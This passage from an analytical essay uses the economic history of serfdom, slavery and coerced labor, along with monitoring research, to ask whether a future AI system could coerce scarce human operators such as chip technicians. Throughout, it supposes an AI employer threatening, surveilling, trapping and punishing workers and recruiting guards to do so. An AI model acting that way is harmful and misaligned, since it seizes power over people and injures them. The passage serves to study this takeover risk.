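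So each employer's threats make every other employer's threats more effective. With the original numbers and a free job worth 0.5, if every runaway reaches a free job, the employer chooses a threat of 0.50 and the worker's utility is zero. If half of all runaways meet another coercer, the threat rises to 0.60 and her utility falls to −0.69. The free job is still worth 0.5, but she is much less likely to reach it unharmed.

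Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to answer Brenner. In the West, towns gave peasants somewhere to go, so the plague probably improved their alternatives by more than it raised prices. In the East, towns were few and weak, and the fall in population coincided with strong western demand for eastern grain. This reading is plausible, and they claim no more for it. Nobody has measured both effects in both halves of Europe, and Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) report in a later version of *Was Domar Right?* that the data for such a comparison do not survive. Because the theory can accommodate either outcome, testing it requires evidence from places where researchers can observe workers' alternatives.

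The effect of scarcity also depends on when the employer invests in coercion. In the basic model, an employer buys the means of coercion after finding a worker. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider an employer who has to buy them beforehand. If workers are scarce, that employer may pay for guards and then find no workers, which makes coercion less attractive. This fits earlier work by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who found that European colonizers were more likely to set up institutions for forcing labor where the population was dense.

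### Bohemian villages

Countries differ so much in their institutions that we learn little about labor scarcity by comparing them. Klein and Ogilvie therefore compared villages within one country, Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. All the villages lived under the same laws. The data come from a 1757 tax register, which officials checked and corrected in four stages. It lists the land, the number of households and the labor owed to the landlord for 11,349 villages. About 84% of the villages owed human labor, and the average village had between 13 and 14 households and owed 27 days of it a week.

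Villages with more land per household, where labor was scarcer, owed more forced labor. In about three-quarters of the villages, 10% more land per household went with 2 to 3.4% more days of work. The effect was roughly three times as large when the count included the work of the oxen and horses that peasants had to bring. Klein and Ogilvie suggest this was because serfs had few other uses for draft animals, and because a landlord could see an animal leaving more easily than a person.

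This correlation could have a hidden cause. Landlords in thinly settled villages might, for example, have wanted a different kind of work done. To address this, Klein and colleagues matched 5,199 of the villages to a register from 1654 and used only the differences in land per household that the older figures could predict. The method works if any hidden causes began to affect forced labor only after 1654. The result held and became somewhat stronger. Where land per household was lowest, 10% more of it raised forced human labor by just under 4%. The effect shrank as land per household increased and reached zero at about 17 hectares, which fewer than one village in twenty exceeded.

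It may have faded because a landlord cannot take labor that serfs need to stay alive. Landlords also became more generous when a village was nearly empty. After the Thirty Years War ended in 1648, they offered building wood and lower dues to anyone who would take over a deserted farm. In 1684 one such settler, Gottfriedt Vllrich, received another year's reduction, with a warning that he would owe the full amount once the village had filled up again. Scarcity did sometimes get workers better terms, but these landlords saw the terms as a temporary way to attract them.

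Bohemian serfs had few ways out. A serf who wanted to leave his village needed the landlord's consent, even to move elsewhere on the same estate. The state obliged landlords to return one another's runaways. Neighbors reported runaways because those left behind had to make up the missing work. Only 3 to 4% of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, compared with 17 to 19% of western Europeans, and most of the country's townspeople lived in towns that belonged to landlords. Klein and Ogilvie found no sign that being near a town reduced the labor a village owed.

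They concluded in 2017 that the labor demand effect had outweighed the outside option effect. Their design can hardly support that. As they note, one village's shortage of workers would barely change what its serfs could earn elsewhere, so comparing neighboring villages can show little of the outside option effect. The later version drops the claim and reports only the net result, that scarcity raised coercion where serfs already had no way out. This narrower finding still damages the argument from dependence, because Bohemian landlords needed the serfs in thinly settled villages more and took more from them.

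### Plague in Estonia

A sudden labor shortage is better evidence than a long-standing one because researchers can compare the same places before and after it. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, studied the manors of Estonia, where a small class of German-speaking nobles held Estonian serfs under a succession of foreign rulers. He collected thousands of documents listing the labor that serfs owed and followed the manors through the plagues of 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12. The population fell by 44% around the first plague and by 57% around the last, from about 400,000 to 170,000. It then took some 60 years to recover.

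Plague deaths varied widely between manors and had no visible connection with what the manors had been like before, so Raster could treat the local death toll as nearly random. He found that where labor became scarcer, lords later demanded substantially more forced work. The increase was larger where serfs had few alternatives and where the lord faced little competition from other employers.

All three plagues came with wars, and during the last war Russia took Estonia from Sweden and restored the German nobles' lost estates. A general hardening of serfdom after 1710 would therefore prove little, because the lords gained power just as they lost workers. The comparison between manors mostly avoids this problem, because the change of ruler affected the whole country while the deaths varied from place to place.

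Estonian lords closed off the serfs' ways out. They controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways, who were easy to recognize because they spoke a different language from the people in charge. The towns lost about as many people as the countryside, so they must have been as short of workers as the manors were. In Postan's account of England, such vacancies freed the serfs, but they did Estonian serfs little good because the serfs could not reach them.

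### Prosecutions in Britain and prisons on the sugar islands

Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman studied workers in industrial Britain, who are closer to chip engineers than serfs on remote estates were. Until 1875, the Master and Servant Acts made it a crime for a worker to leave a job before the contract ran out. Naidu and Yuchtman found that when rising prices increased the demand for workers in textiles, iron and coal, employers prosecuted more of them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an early version of the study as evidence for the labor demand effect. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in the counties where employers had prosecuted more workers.

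These workers earned wages, lived in a country with many towns, and had signed their contracts without being punished for hesitating. They faced legal punishment only if they left early. Yet employers used the law most when workers had the best reasons to leave. A long contract with a severe penalty for quitting might be enough for a modern employer to hold operators in the same way, without anything like serfdom.

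Christian Dippel, Avner Greif and Daniel Trefler directly studied workers' outside option on 14 British sugar islands in the Caribbean, from the end of slavery in 1838 to 1913. Freed workers could leave the plantations and farm small plots. Politically influential planters could get colonial governments to make this harder, for example by evicting people who farmed land without title. On islands where the planters lost power, fewer people went to prison and farm wages rose, even as formal employment in agriculture declined. Raster cites the study among those showing that outside options can weaken or reverse the effect of scarcity.

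It also shows that politics partly determines workers' outside options. The planters tried to make their workers' alternatives worse, and how far they succeeded depended on who governed the island, the variable Domar had left unexplained.

In all these places, some law or government had already given employers the means to coerce. The evidence is about what employers do with such power when labor becomes scarce. It doesn't show whether scarcity leads those without that power to acquire it, which is the question that matters for an AI system acting alone.

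### What scarcity would mean for operators

When a plague kills a third of the workers, the survivors become more valuable both to their lord and to employers in the town, so the two effects compete. Automation could separate these effects. Machines could take over most jobs while the number of people stayed the same, and the tasks machines still could not do would hold up everything else. An operator who can do one of those tasks becomes more valuable to whoever runs the AI system, but her other prospects may get worse because the jobs she might have moved to are gone.

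In the model, that combination is worse for the worker than anything in the table above. If the value of a success rises to 3 while her outside option falls from 0 to −0.3, the threat rises to 0.65 and her utility falls to −0.95. By contrast, Domar's landlords faced workers whom other employers also wanted.

This applies to specialists. The unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces would not be scarce if most of humanity were looking for work. Their wages might fall close to what it costs to keep a person alive. Domar's rule suggests that nobody would then bother to force these workers, who could quit but would have nowhere better to go. If free workers earn 22 and forced workers cost 20 to keep, a free worker is the better choice if he produces just 3 more than a forced one.

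A specialist can be indispensable to one employer without being expensive to hire. In Domar's account, labor is expensive because employers compete for it, or because workers can support themselves on free land. An engineer who understands one irreplaceable machine may be worth a fortune to its owner and almost nothing to anyone else. If she cannot hold out for a share of that fortune, her free wage (Wf) can be modest, and the owner gains little by forcing her to work. If a second employer wants the same skill, or if she can afford to refuse and wait, Wf rises, and so does the amount the owner would save by coercing her.

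Competition between employers protects operators only while they can move from one employer to another. Suppose two AI developers need the same few hundred people who can repair lithography machines. Bidding between the developers raises the repairers' pay and gives each repairer another place to work, but it also gives both developers a reason to want the bidding to stop. Russian landowners wanted serfdom because competition for peasants was reducing their income.

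Employers can also use training to limit workers' options for leaving. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a coercive employer has more reason than an ordinary one to invest in whatever raises a worker's output in her present job by more than it raises her value elsewhere. For example, an operator might become excellent at running a control system that exists at only one site, a skill worth nothing anywhere else. She would be better served by general skills that another employer would pay for.

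An economy that people ran for themselves, with their own farms, workshops and power supply, would give operators an alternative that did not depend on any AI employer wanting them, as free land did for farmers in the American North. It would not need to be as rich as the economy that AI systems run, only good enough to make leaving a real choice, but it would have to be beyond the coercer's reach. Most Bohemian townspeople lived under a landlord themselves, so a serf who reached a town had often just changed lords. A human economy that got its electricity or medicines from the AI system operators were fleeing would have the same weakness.

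### When rivals bid and when they close the exits

Russia's landowners disagreed about whether to tie peasants to the land. The great lay and church landowners, Domar's magnates, favored free movement because they could draw peasants away from struggling servitors by offering better privileges and protection. The servitors wanted the government to forbid peasants from moving. When leaders of the gentry negotiated in 1610 and 1611 to put a Polish prince on the throne in Moscow, they asked for a clause imposing such a ban. By then Ivan the Terrible and a period of civil war had broken the power of many magnates, and the peasants had lost rich employers who shared their interest in free movement.

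Rival AI systems, or the companies and states that command them, could divide in the same way. One with plenty of money, energy or medicine to offer would expect to win an open contest for operators and would have no reason to end it. One that kept losing its technicians but had influence over a government would ask for exit bans, long compulsory contracts or an emergency draft. Operators would then depend on the rich bidder to defend their freedom to move, and it would have no reason to do so once it had driven out all its rivals.

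Employers who agree not to poach workers may still be tempted to break the agreement. Klein and colleagues describe this problem among landlords as free riding. Each lord benefited when the others refused to take in runaways, but could also gain by quietly taking them in himself. Bohemia's rulers solved the problem by acting as a referee, with laws that let the lords commit to not competing for serfs. Without a referee, such agreements tend to break down, and the temptation to cheat grows with the worker's value. The owner of a stalled chip factory might pay almost anything for the one person who could restart it, even if hiring her broke an agreement with her previous employer.

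Several circumstances would make it easier to stop operators from leaving. Copies of a single AI system with the same aims would not compete with each other for operators. Separate systems might enforce an agreement among themselves if they could inspect one another's hiring, though nobody has shown that they could or would. States could act as the Bohemian crown did, by treating key technicians as a strategic resource and sending back those who left. Some fields also have so few specialists that every possible employer would know them by name, so a lithography engineer who fled would be at least as easy to identify as an Estonian-speaking serf in a German-speaking town.

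Operators would benefit if AI employers had divided interests. Domar thought English landlords failed to restore serfdom partly because the plague had hurt some much more than others. AI employers with very different shortages would also struggle to agree on a common rule, since a developer with too few technicians wants to recruit and one with enough wants to keep its staff. A shock that took the same share of staff from all of them would bring their interests closer together. Operators would also benefit if the governments that host chip factories, power plants and data centers remained at odds, because each could gain by taking in the others' engineers. Even one country doing so would make it harder for the rest to keep theirs.

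## Which work can be forced, and what surveillance changes

An employer whose workers cannot leave still has to get good work out of them. A threat can keep an engineer at her post, but it is much less effective at making her notice that a pump sounds wrong or report it. How much this protects operators depends on what their jobs require and how much of their work the employer can see.

### Exertion and care

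In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea (1984) argued that whether slaves were whipped or rewarded with money or freedom depended on the nature of their work. Effort-intensive work, such as digging ditches, depends mainly on exertion, while care-intensive work, such as tending vines, depends mainly on attention and judgment. Every job takes some of both, in different proportions.

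Fear and anger put people in a state psychologists call high arousal. Fenoaltea argues that this helps with physical tasks and hurts mental ones, so a frightened man may dig faster but will prune badly. He cites, among other evidence, an estimate that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. This evidence is weak, because the estimate closely resembles the wartime claims of the American writer S. L. A. Marshall, for which later historians found little support.

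The historical pattern is better evidence. Convicts worked on road gangs in antiquity, and slaves worked the mines. At Potosí, the silver-mining center in present-day Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, slave miners won their freedom unusually often. Fenoaltea thinks this was because they extracted precious metal from river deposits, which took more care than strength.

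But a scarcity of skilled workers could also explain part of this pattern. The pick-men at Potosí may have been free because other mine owners wanted them, whether or not fear would have worsened their aim. Fenoaltea's examples show that careful work was seldom forced, but they don't show that fear was the reason.

His other argument, which does not depend on the psychology of fear, is that a careless or angry worker costs more when there is more to break. Fenoaltea calculates that on American cotton plantations in 1860, each slave could ruin equipment, animals and buildings worth about $200, a quarter of an average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, planting the vines in one slave's care had cost about five times as much as buying the slave. The Roman estate writer Columella disapproved of chain gangs, wanted overseers who could manage men without cruelty, and advised letting slaves rest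 in the infirmary even if they were only pretending to be ill.

Chip factories are an extreme version of the vineyard case. The most advanced lithography machines cost well over $100 million each, and a technician who services one may reach inside it every week.

Vineyards also needed heavy digging, which an owner could speed up with beatings. Fenoaltea suggests that established estates might have done better to hire outside gangs for it, because beaten slaves would no longer look after the vines. An AI employer could divide its workforce in the same way, threatening the people who haul equipment and treating its technicians well. The technicians' good conditions would then be weak evidence of how other workers were living.

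### Fear or bad information

Dari-Mattiacci, in *Slavery and Freedom*, looks at the same pattern in ancient Rome, where some slaves earned enough to buy their freedom and a few freedmen became richer than senators. He attributes it to how well masters could observe the work. When a master can easily tell whether a slave has worked hard, he loses little by using threats, because he never has to punish a slave who obeys. When he often misjudges the work, he punishes slaves who did it well. He also has to make the punishment larger, because a slave who expects to be misjudged however he works has less reason to take care. Large and frequent punishments injure slaves the master has invested in.

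An invented example shows how much misjudgment matters. Suppose the master condemns 2% of careful work and 92% of careless work on a simple task, but 30% of careful work and 50% of careless work on a difficult one. Carelessness then raises the chance of being condemned by 90 percentage points on the simple task and only 20 on the difficult one, so a reward or punishment must be 4.5 times as large on the difficult task to have the same effect. On the simple task, a master who uses rewards would have to reward a careful worker 98% of the time, while one who uses punishments would punish her 2% of the time. He therefore loses less by punishing unless each unit of punishment leads to more than 49 units of lost work. On the difficult task, that threshold falls to 2.3 units.

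Employers can also redesign work to make it easier to judge. According to the National Humanities Center, gang labor on plantations split cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer could supervise closely, with field hands moving in step under someone carrying a whip. Employers therefore have some control over whether a job can be forced. An AI system could similarly break a repair into fifty small steps, each with its own test.

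Which explanation is right matters a great deal to operators. If fear itself spoils careful work, a camera will not help, and might make the work worse by adding to the fear. If the trouble is bad information, better monitoring removes it, and masters can return to threats in jobs where they once had to pay. Dari-Mattiacci accepts this consequence, and writes of a natural limit to punishment that changes with the monitoring technology.

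### Why a forced worker avoids learning the job

Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer a third explanation for why force and skill seldom go together. In their model, an employer threatens a more valuable worker harder, which gives workers a reason not to become more valuable to their employer. A technician who learned the quirks of her employer's machines would end up slightly worse off, even before counting the time she spent learning. She would benefit more from learning something that improved her outside option.

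A coerced worker therefore learns too few skills that are useful only to her present employer and many that would be useful elsewhere. She will be slow to learn his machinery even if he pays to train her. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that she has an incentive to sabotage his equipment, even if she isn't angry with him, because a less productive employer threatens her less.

They suggest that Fenoaltea may have observed this, if careful work also needs the most knowledge of a particular site. That assumption is reasonable for chip factories. The mechanism also requires workers to foresee how their employer will respond to their skill, which seems plausible for an engineer who has seen her most skilled colleague lose the right to travel.

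### Three operators

| Work | What it mostly takes | When bad work shows | What a bad worker can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauling, cabling and assembly | Exertion and following instructions | Usually at the next test | A component, or a rack of chips |
| Grid control | Long attention, then judgment in an emergency | At once, or only after a missed warning | Power to a whole region |
| Chip-factory maintenance | Diagnosis and knowledge of one site | Sometimes weeks later | Batches of wafers, or a machine |

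Hauling and assembly would be the easiest work to force, especially when an AI directs the workers by earpiece. If the job is to push a rack to a numbered bay and plug in numbered cables, the next test will show most bad work. But a rack of AI chips can cost millions of dollars, so a resentful hauler can do more harm in a minute than a cotton picker could in a year.

A grid controller spends most of a shift watching a system that is working, but her employer would need her to be alert when it fails. In August 2003, a combination of overgrown trees, line failures and a software fault cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official inquiry found that controllers at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had not realized that their alarm system had stopped working. Nobody was threatening those controllers, whereas one who expected a beating for every mistake would have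 a further reason to keep quiet about it when her employer most needed to know.

Chip-factory maintenance is hardest to force because much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully write down. In his debate with Cotra, Lee says he thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know that a certain machine needs certain settings or a certain problem appears. Lee expects that factories have already automated most routine tasks, so the remaining workers are there largely to handle breakdowns. He also suspects that moving chip-making to America may be hard less because workers are scarce than because Taiwanese experts' knowledge is difficult to transfer.

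Other evidence supports Lee's general point. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from written descriptions alone, and that all the successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. Intel has long had a policy called "Copy Exactly!" for equipping new factories. It reproduces an existing plant down to details with no known importance, because some of them turn out to matter. Small errors can also be expensive. In 2019, TSMC had to scrap wafers after a supplier delivered a defective chemical, and it estimated the lost revenue for the quarter at about $550 million.

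Tacit knowledge limits what an employer can get by threatening workers. An employer can force a technician to answer a question, but has to know which question to ask. If she leaves out an adjustment that keeps a machine stable in humid weather, the failure will look like bad luck. She may also leave it out unintentionally because she has never put it into words, and punishing her for that would only teach her to say less.

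Cotra gives two reasons to think the obstacle will not last. First, automating the Taiwanese expert's job is profitable, so companies will train AI systems to do it. Second, an AI that learns quickly enough could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Both seem plausible, though trial and error could ruin many wafers. Training by companies would require the experts' cooperation, or at least recordings of them at work, so the experts have a reason to guard what they know.

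### Ironworkers, aircraft designers and rocket prisoners

If careful work resisted every kind of force, slaveholders could not have run ironworks. They did, at a profit, by adding pay.

William Weaver and a partner bought a forge in Virginia in 1814. He started with white laborers and slaves hired from other owners. In 1815 he bought 11 people, among them a valuable ironworker named Tooler. According to The UncommonWealth, a history site about Virginia, they became the core of his skilled crew. By 1858 Weaver held close to 70 men, women and children. WSLS's *Story of Buffalo Forge reveals history of enslaved people near Glasgow* (2023) quotes a university archivist who says Weaver made a fortune.

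According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of *Bond of Iron*, Charles Dew's history of Weaver's iron business, Weaver trained his workers in the intricacies of forge work, set each a quota, and paid wages for any iron beyond it, a system known as overwork. Fenoaltea cites research suggesting that ironworks in Maryland and Virginia generally preferred such payments to the whip, while the mines did not.

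Overwork was far from partnership. The quota itself was unpaid, and a man who refused it could be whipped or sold away from his family. But the payments got Weaver work beyond the quota, which his threats did not. Sam Williams, one of the forge's most skilled workers, took on overwork only when he chose to.

Being hard to replace did not guarantee decent treatment either. In 1771 the authorities in Maryland jailed Anthony, an enslaved blacksmith at the Baltimore Iron Works, for robbing a store. According to Mount Clare's *Anthony, Blacksmith*, he had probably stolen food. His overseer worried about running the forge without him and wrote, "We shall feel the loss of Anthony's time very much." Four years later the works was so short of corn that its animals and workers were starving, including the skilled workers its owners depended on. The owners, who lived elsewhere, had quarreled and failed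 to send their share.

The Soviet Union forced prisoners to do more difficult work. Arrested engineers designed weapons and equipment in *sharashki*, prison design bureaus run by the secret police. In the late 1930s the police assembled many of the country's leading aircraft designers in one of these bureaus. Andrei Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2 bomber there, and Vladimir Petlyakov's team designed the Pe-2 dive bomber, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000.

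The prisoners had beds, warm rooms, books and much better food than in the labor camps, and they could hope for release if a design succeeded. Petlyakov left prison in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941. Prisoners could also be sent back to the camps. In the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model's terms, the state had made the alternative so bad that it needed to offer only modest rewards. Many of the engineers also wanted their country to win the war, a motive that an AI employer could not count on.

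The state failed before the design work began, by arresting these people on invented charges and treating some of them so badly that they were lucky to survive to do it. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, nearly died in the Kolyma gold mines before his transfer to a prison design bureau. The state shot the director and the chief engineer of the rocket institute where he had worked. It is also hard to credit force with the aircraft, since Tupolev designed successful ones both before his arrest and after his release.

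Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had been a prisoner in a sharashka near Moscow, and he set his novel *In the First Circle* in one. An engineer in the novel solves the design of a telephone scrambler, burns the drawing, and then bargains with the officials who need it. The episode is fiction, but it shows that an expert's position is strongest when the design exists only in his head, because officials can threaten him but cannot get the design without his cooperation.

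German armaments production relied on much cruder force. From late 1943, prisoners of the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp assembled between 5,000 and 6,000 V-2 rockets in tunnels, under SS guards and alongside German civilian workers. Of roughly 60,000 people sent to the Mittelbau camps, about 20,000 died. In 1943 the SS introduced vouchers that let prisoners who worked hard buy cigarettes and extra food, because terror was not getting enough work out of them. The vouchers made little difference to most prisoners' chances of surviving.

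Survivors described bad welds, loosened screws and parts left out. The SS hanged many prisoners for sabotage, some of whom had probably only made a mistake or taken a scrap of leather for a shoe. Many V-2s failed, but the rocket was new, the design kept changing, and the workers were starving, so nobody can say how many failures were deliberate. The guards had the same difficulty, because a failed joint looks the same whether the welder was hostile, exhausted or badly trained.

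In all three places, people produced complicated things under coercion. Weaver and the Soviet police got skilled work by adding rewards, but the rewards could be far smaller than a free expert would have demanded. The need for care protects an operator from an employer that only uses threats, but much less from one that holds her captive and pays her a little.

### What it is worth to watch

Free workers also gain from being hard to watch. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz (1984), explains how. If an employer can only occasionally tell who is shirking, the threat of dismissal has to be a serious one. The employer makes it serious by paying more than workers could expect elsewhere, so that losing the job hurts. Economists call this an efficiency wage. In the model, the lowest wage that stops workers from shirking is

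w = b + e + (e/q)(h + s + r)

Here b is a worker's income when unemployed, e is the pay that would just compensate her for the effort, and q is how often a year the employer would catch her shirking. In the last bracket, h is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs, s is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, and r is the rate at which workers discount the future. The premium is larger when new jobs are easy to find, because workers then lose less by being dismissed.

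Suppose that b is 20, e is 10, and h, s and r add up to 1.25. If the employer would catch a shirking worker once every two years, it has to pay her 55, including a premium of 25. If it would catch her five times a year, 32.5 is enough. With continuous monitoring, the wage falls to just above 30, which only covers her effort and what she would have received while unemployed. Closer monitoring has cut her pay by nearly half, even though the employer has threatened nothing worse than dismissal.

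So surveillance makes honest employment cheaper too. To find out whether it also favors coercion, we have to compare an employer that can watch with one that can watch and threaten. Acemoglu and Wolitzky briefly consider an employer that can see effort perfectly and dictate it. It no longer has to wait for a success before paying. It pays for the effort itself, and its profit is

aPx − (ū − g + c(a)) − ηχ(g)

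Each unit of threat now saves a full unit of pay. When effort was invisible, it saved only a, the chance that the worker would succeed and collect her wage. The employer therefore keeps adding coercive capacity until

ηχ′(g) = 1

This condition does not include the price of output or the outside option, so coercion no longer depends on either. The table below uses the same numbers as the earlier examples, with ū = 0 and Px = 2.69.

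| Case | Effort a | Threat g | Average pay | Employer's profit | Worker's utility | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort hidden, no threats | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Effort hidden, threats | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.58 | 0.06 |
| Effort visible, no threats | 0.63 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Effort visible, threats | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.20 | −0.99 | 0.21 |

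An employer that had to choose between watching and threatening would do slightly better by watching, with a profit of 0.70 rather than 0.65. The worker would work harder than if nobody watched her, but the employer would pay her for the extra effort. She would be no worse off, because in this model she never gets more than her outside option, whether or not she is watched.

Operators should worry about threats combined with monitoring. Adding threats gains the employer 0.15 when effort is hidden and 0.50 when it is visible, so perfect monitoring would more than triple the highest fixed cost of coercion the employer would accept. The threat also rises from 0.58 to just under 1, where it stops because the worker's pay has reached zero and the model does not allow negative pay.

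If her outside option improves by 0.2, the threat stays at about 1. She still gains the 0.2, but she no longer gets the small benefit of a milder employer. For the same reason, a worker whose skill raises the value of success to 3 faces hardly any additional threat, so she has less reason to stay unskilled. The employer never mistakes good work for bad, so it doesn't have to injure anyone who obeys. Perfect observation therefore removes most of the obstacles to forcing careful work that Dari-Mattiacci, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky, identified. It doesn't remove Fenoaltea's, because a person may still be frightened when a machine watches her constantly.

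### What happens when employers watch people

An experiment in Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) suggests that control can backfire. One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could set a minimum or leave the choice free. A selfish agent would give nothing if left free and only the minimum if one was set, so a principal facing selfish agents should always set a minimum.

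Most agents were not so selfish, and many gave less when the principal controlled them. Agents gave about 12 points on average when the principal required at least 5, but about 25 when left free. When the principal required at least 20, the average was almost the same as with no minimum, because the higher minimum offset the loss of goodwill. Agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Most principals seem to have expected this, since they chose not to impose the smaller minimums.

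Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 people and published the results in 2012. They found hidden costs again, but usually too small to make control a mistake. In both studies the agents began with some goodwill toward the principal, whereas an operator who works under threat of violence has little goodwill left to withdraw. The result is more relevant to an AI employer that treats people fairly and is considering tighter control. Mild controls might lose it more than they gained, whereas very strict ones might not.

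Evidence from real workplaces is mixed, as Fenoaltea might have predicted. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied American restaurant chains that installed software to detect something definite, suspicious transactions. They found that theft fell and revenue rose, apparently because waiters put their energy into selling. Daniel Ravid and colleagues, in a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring across many kinds of job, found on average no improvement in performance and slightly more stress.

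Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes a case closer to the chip technician's. Workers at a mobile-phone factory in China had found faster ways of doing their jobs, but they hid them and went back to the official method when managers could see the line. When Bernstein had curtains hung around some of the lines, output there rose by 10 to 15%. The managers had learned less because they watched constantly. These workers had mostly harmless motives, such as avoiding the trouble of explaining themselves, and coerced workers would have stronger reasons to mislead whoever was watching.

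Bradley Staats and colleagues (2017) studied electronic badges that recorded whether hospital staff washed their hands when entering and leaving patients' rooms. Compliance rose sharply, began to decline after about two years, and fell below its original level where hospitals stopped the monitoring. Monitoring could enforce a careful act that the badges could detect, but it did not lead staff to do it for its own sake.

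Software that manages people is already widespread. In a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 6,000 managers in six countries answered questions about tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. About 90% of the American firms used at least one, compared with 79% of the European firms and 40% of the Japanese firms. Managers mostly thought the tools improved their decisions, though many worried that they could not follow how the software reached its results or tell who was accountable for it. The survey covered adoption and opinion but did not measure whether anyone worked better.

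In experiments by Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024), people who believed an AI was monitoring them complained more than those who believed a person was, and in one experiment they came up with fewer ideas. The difference shrank when the researchers presented the monitoring as help rather than judgment. The participants risked at most a poor evaluation, and they could say what they thought of the monitoring.

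### Whether an AI that can check the expert still needs her

Cameras and equipment logs can record where a technician looks, how long she hesitates, and how tightly she fastens each bolt. An AI could learn a good deal about her attention from these records, including whether she skipped an inspection or was falling asleep. It could also check her work by testing whether the machine prints clean wafers again.

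Judgment is harder to observe because it often results in no visible action. A technician may decide not to replace a part that would last another year or, if hostile, not to mention a crack. To tell whether a technician withheld a diagnosis or honestly missed the problem, the AI has to know roughly what a good technician would have found, which requires much of the same knowledge.

An AI could get around this by asking two technicians separately and treating any disagreement as suspicious, even if it doesn't know the answer itself. That takes more experts, who are scarce, and it fails if they have all agreed on what to leave out. The AI could also wait until a machine breaks down and punish whoever serviced it last. But machines break for many reasons, so the AI would again punish careful people by mistake.

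In the opposite case, the AI can check every decision before anyone acts on it. It could then give the instructions itself and would need only someone with steady hands to carry them out, which is the kind of work that threats suit best. The expert would lose her bargaining power, but the AI would also lose its reason to hold her in particular, because it could replace her with whoever was easiest to find.

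The dangerous stage lies in between, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. An AI might be able to confirm within an hour that a lithography machine is working again without knowing how to repair it. It would then need the expert badly, but it could also reward her successes and punish her failures with few mistakes. She would lose most of the protection that comes from being hard to judge, though faults that take months to appear would still give her some cover.

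The recordings used to discipline her would also help train her replacement, since Cotra expects AI systems to learn the job from the same data. A technician who realized this would work like the people in the phone factory Bernstein studied, following the manual on camera and keeping the better method to herself. She could do this only as long as the machines ran well enough on the official method.

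An employer that expects to need a worker only briefly has less reason to treat her gently. Dew (1974), in *Disciplining Slave Ironworkers in the Antebellum South*, describes how the politician John C. Calhoun, himself a slaveholder, reacted in 1845 when he learned that his son-in-law meant to rent out his slaves. Calhoun warned that a man who hires slaves has no incentive to take good care of them and generally tries to get as much out of them as he can. He was worried enough to offer to buy the slaves himself. Dari-Mattiacci's Roman master held back from whipping partly because he would have an injured slave on his hands for years. An AI system that expected robots to replace its human operators by next spring would, like the man who hires slaves, have less reason to treat those operators well.

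## Who would do the enforcing, and how workers resist

An AI system without robots cannot lock a door or hit anyone, so it would need people to carry out its threats, and those people could also refuse. It would have to pay, persuade or threaten them, and threatening them would require more people to enforce those threats. The Acemoglu–Wolitzky model leaves out this difficulty because it assumes the employer can buy coercive capacity at a known price.

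### Guards who need guarding

Guarding the guards takes few extra people if each guard can watch several others. If each can watch ten, 1,000 captive workers need 100 guards, who need ten guards, who need one, for a total of 1,111 people. In general, if it takes m guards to watch one person, the total per worker, including the worker, is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) people. That comes to 1.11 when m is 0.1 and 2 when m is 0.5. *Slavery and other property rights* (Lagerlöf 2006) uses this sum to justify treating guards as slaves who also need watching.

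The sum does not specify who controls the last guard, and it is based on the assumption that an armed guard is no harder to control than an unarmed worker. An AI could watch the last guard on camera, but if she disobeyed, it would have to get the ten people under her to punish her. Dictators rely on much the same arrangement, in which each guard obeys because he expects the others to obey. It can fail within a day, as it did in Romania in December 1989, when the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital by helicopter.

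### When guards cost more than they save

In Lagerlöf's model, the elite of a farming society chooses the arrangement that earns it the most. It can share the harvest equally with everyone, own the land and hire free workers, or own both the land and the workers. Slaves and their guards get just enough to live on. Guards produce nothing, so each one means one fewer person working in the fields.

In the following example, each person needs 1 unit of output to subsist, every four workers need one guard (including guards who watch other guards), and output is the square root of 400 times the number of workers. Population means the number of people per member of the elite.

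| Population | Free wage | Elite income, equal sharing | Elite income, free labor | Elite income, slavery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 16.9 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 44.7 | 60 |
| 80 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 89.4 | 80 |

With a population of 20, free workers earn more than twice what it costs to keep a slave, so slavery is more profitable for the elite even though four of the 20 people do nothing but stand guard. With 80, the free wage has fallen almost to subsistence. Slavery would save the elite very little per worker and take 16 people out of the fields, so free labor is more profitable. With a population of 1, the elite can't spare anyone for guard duty and does best by sharing.

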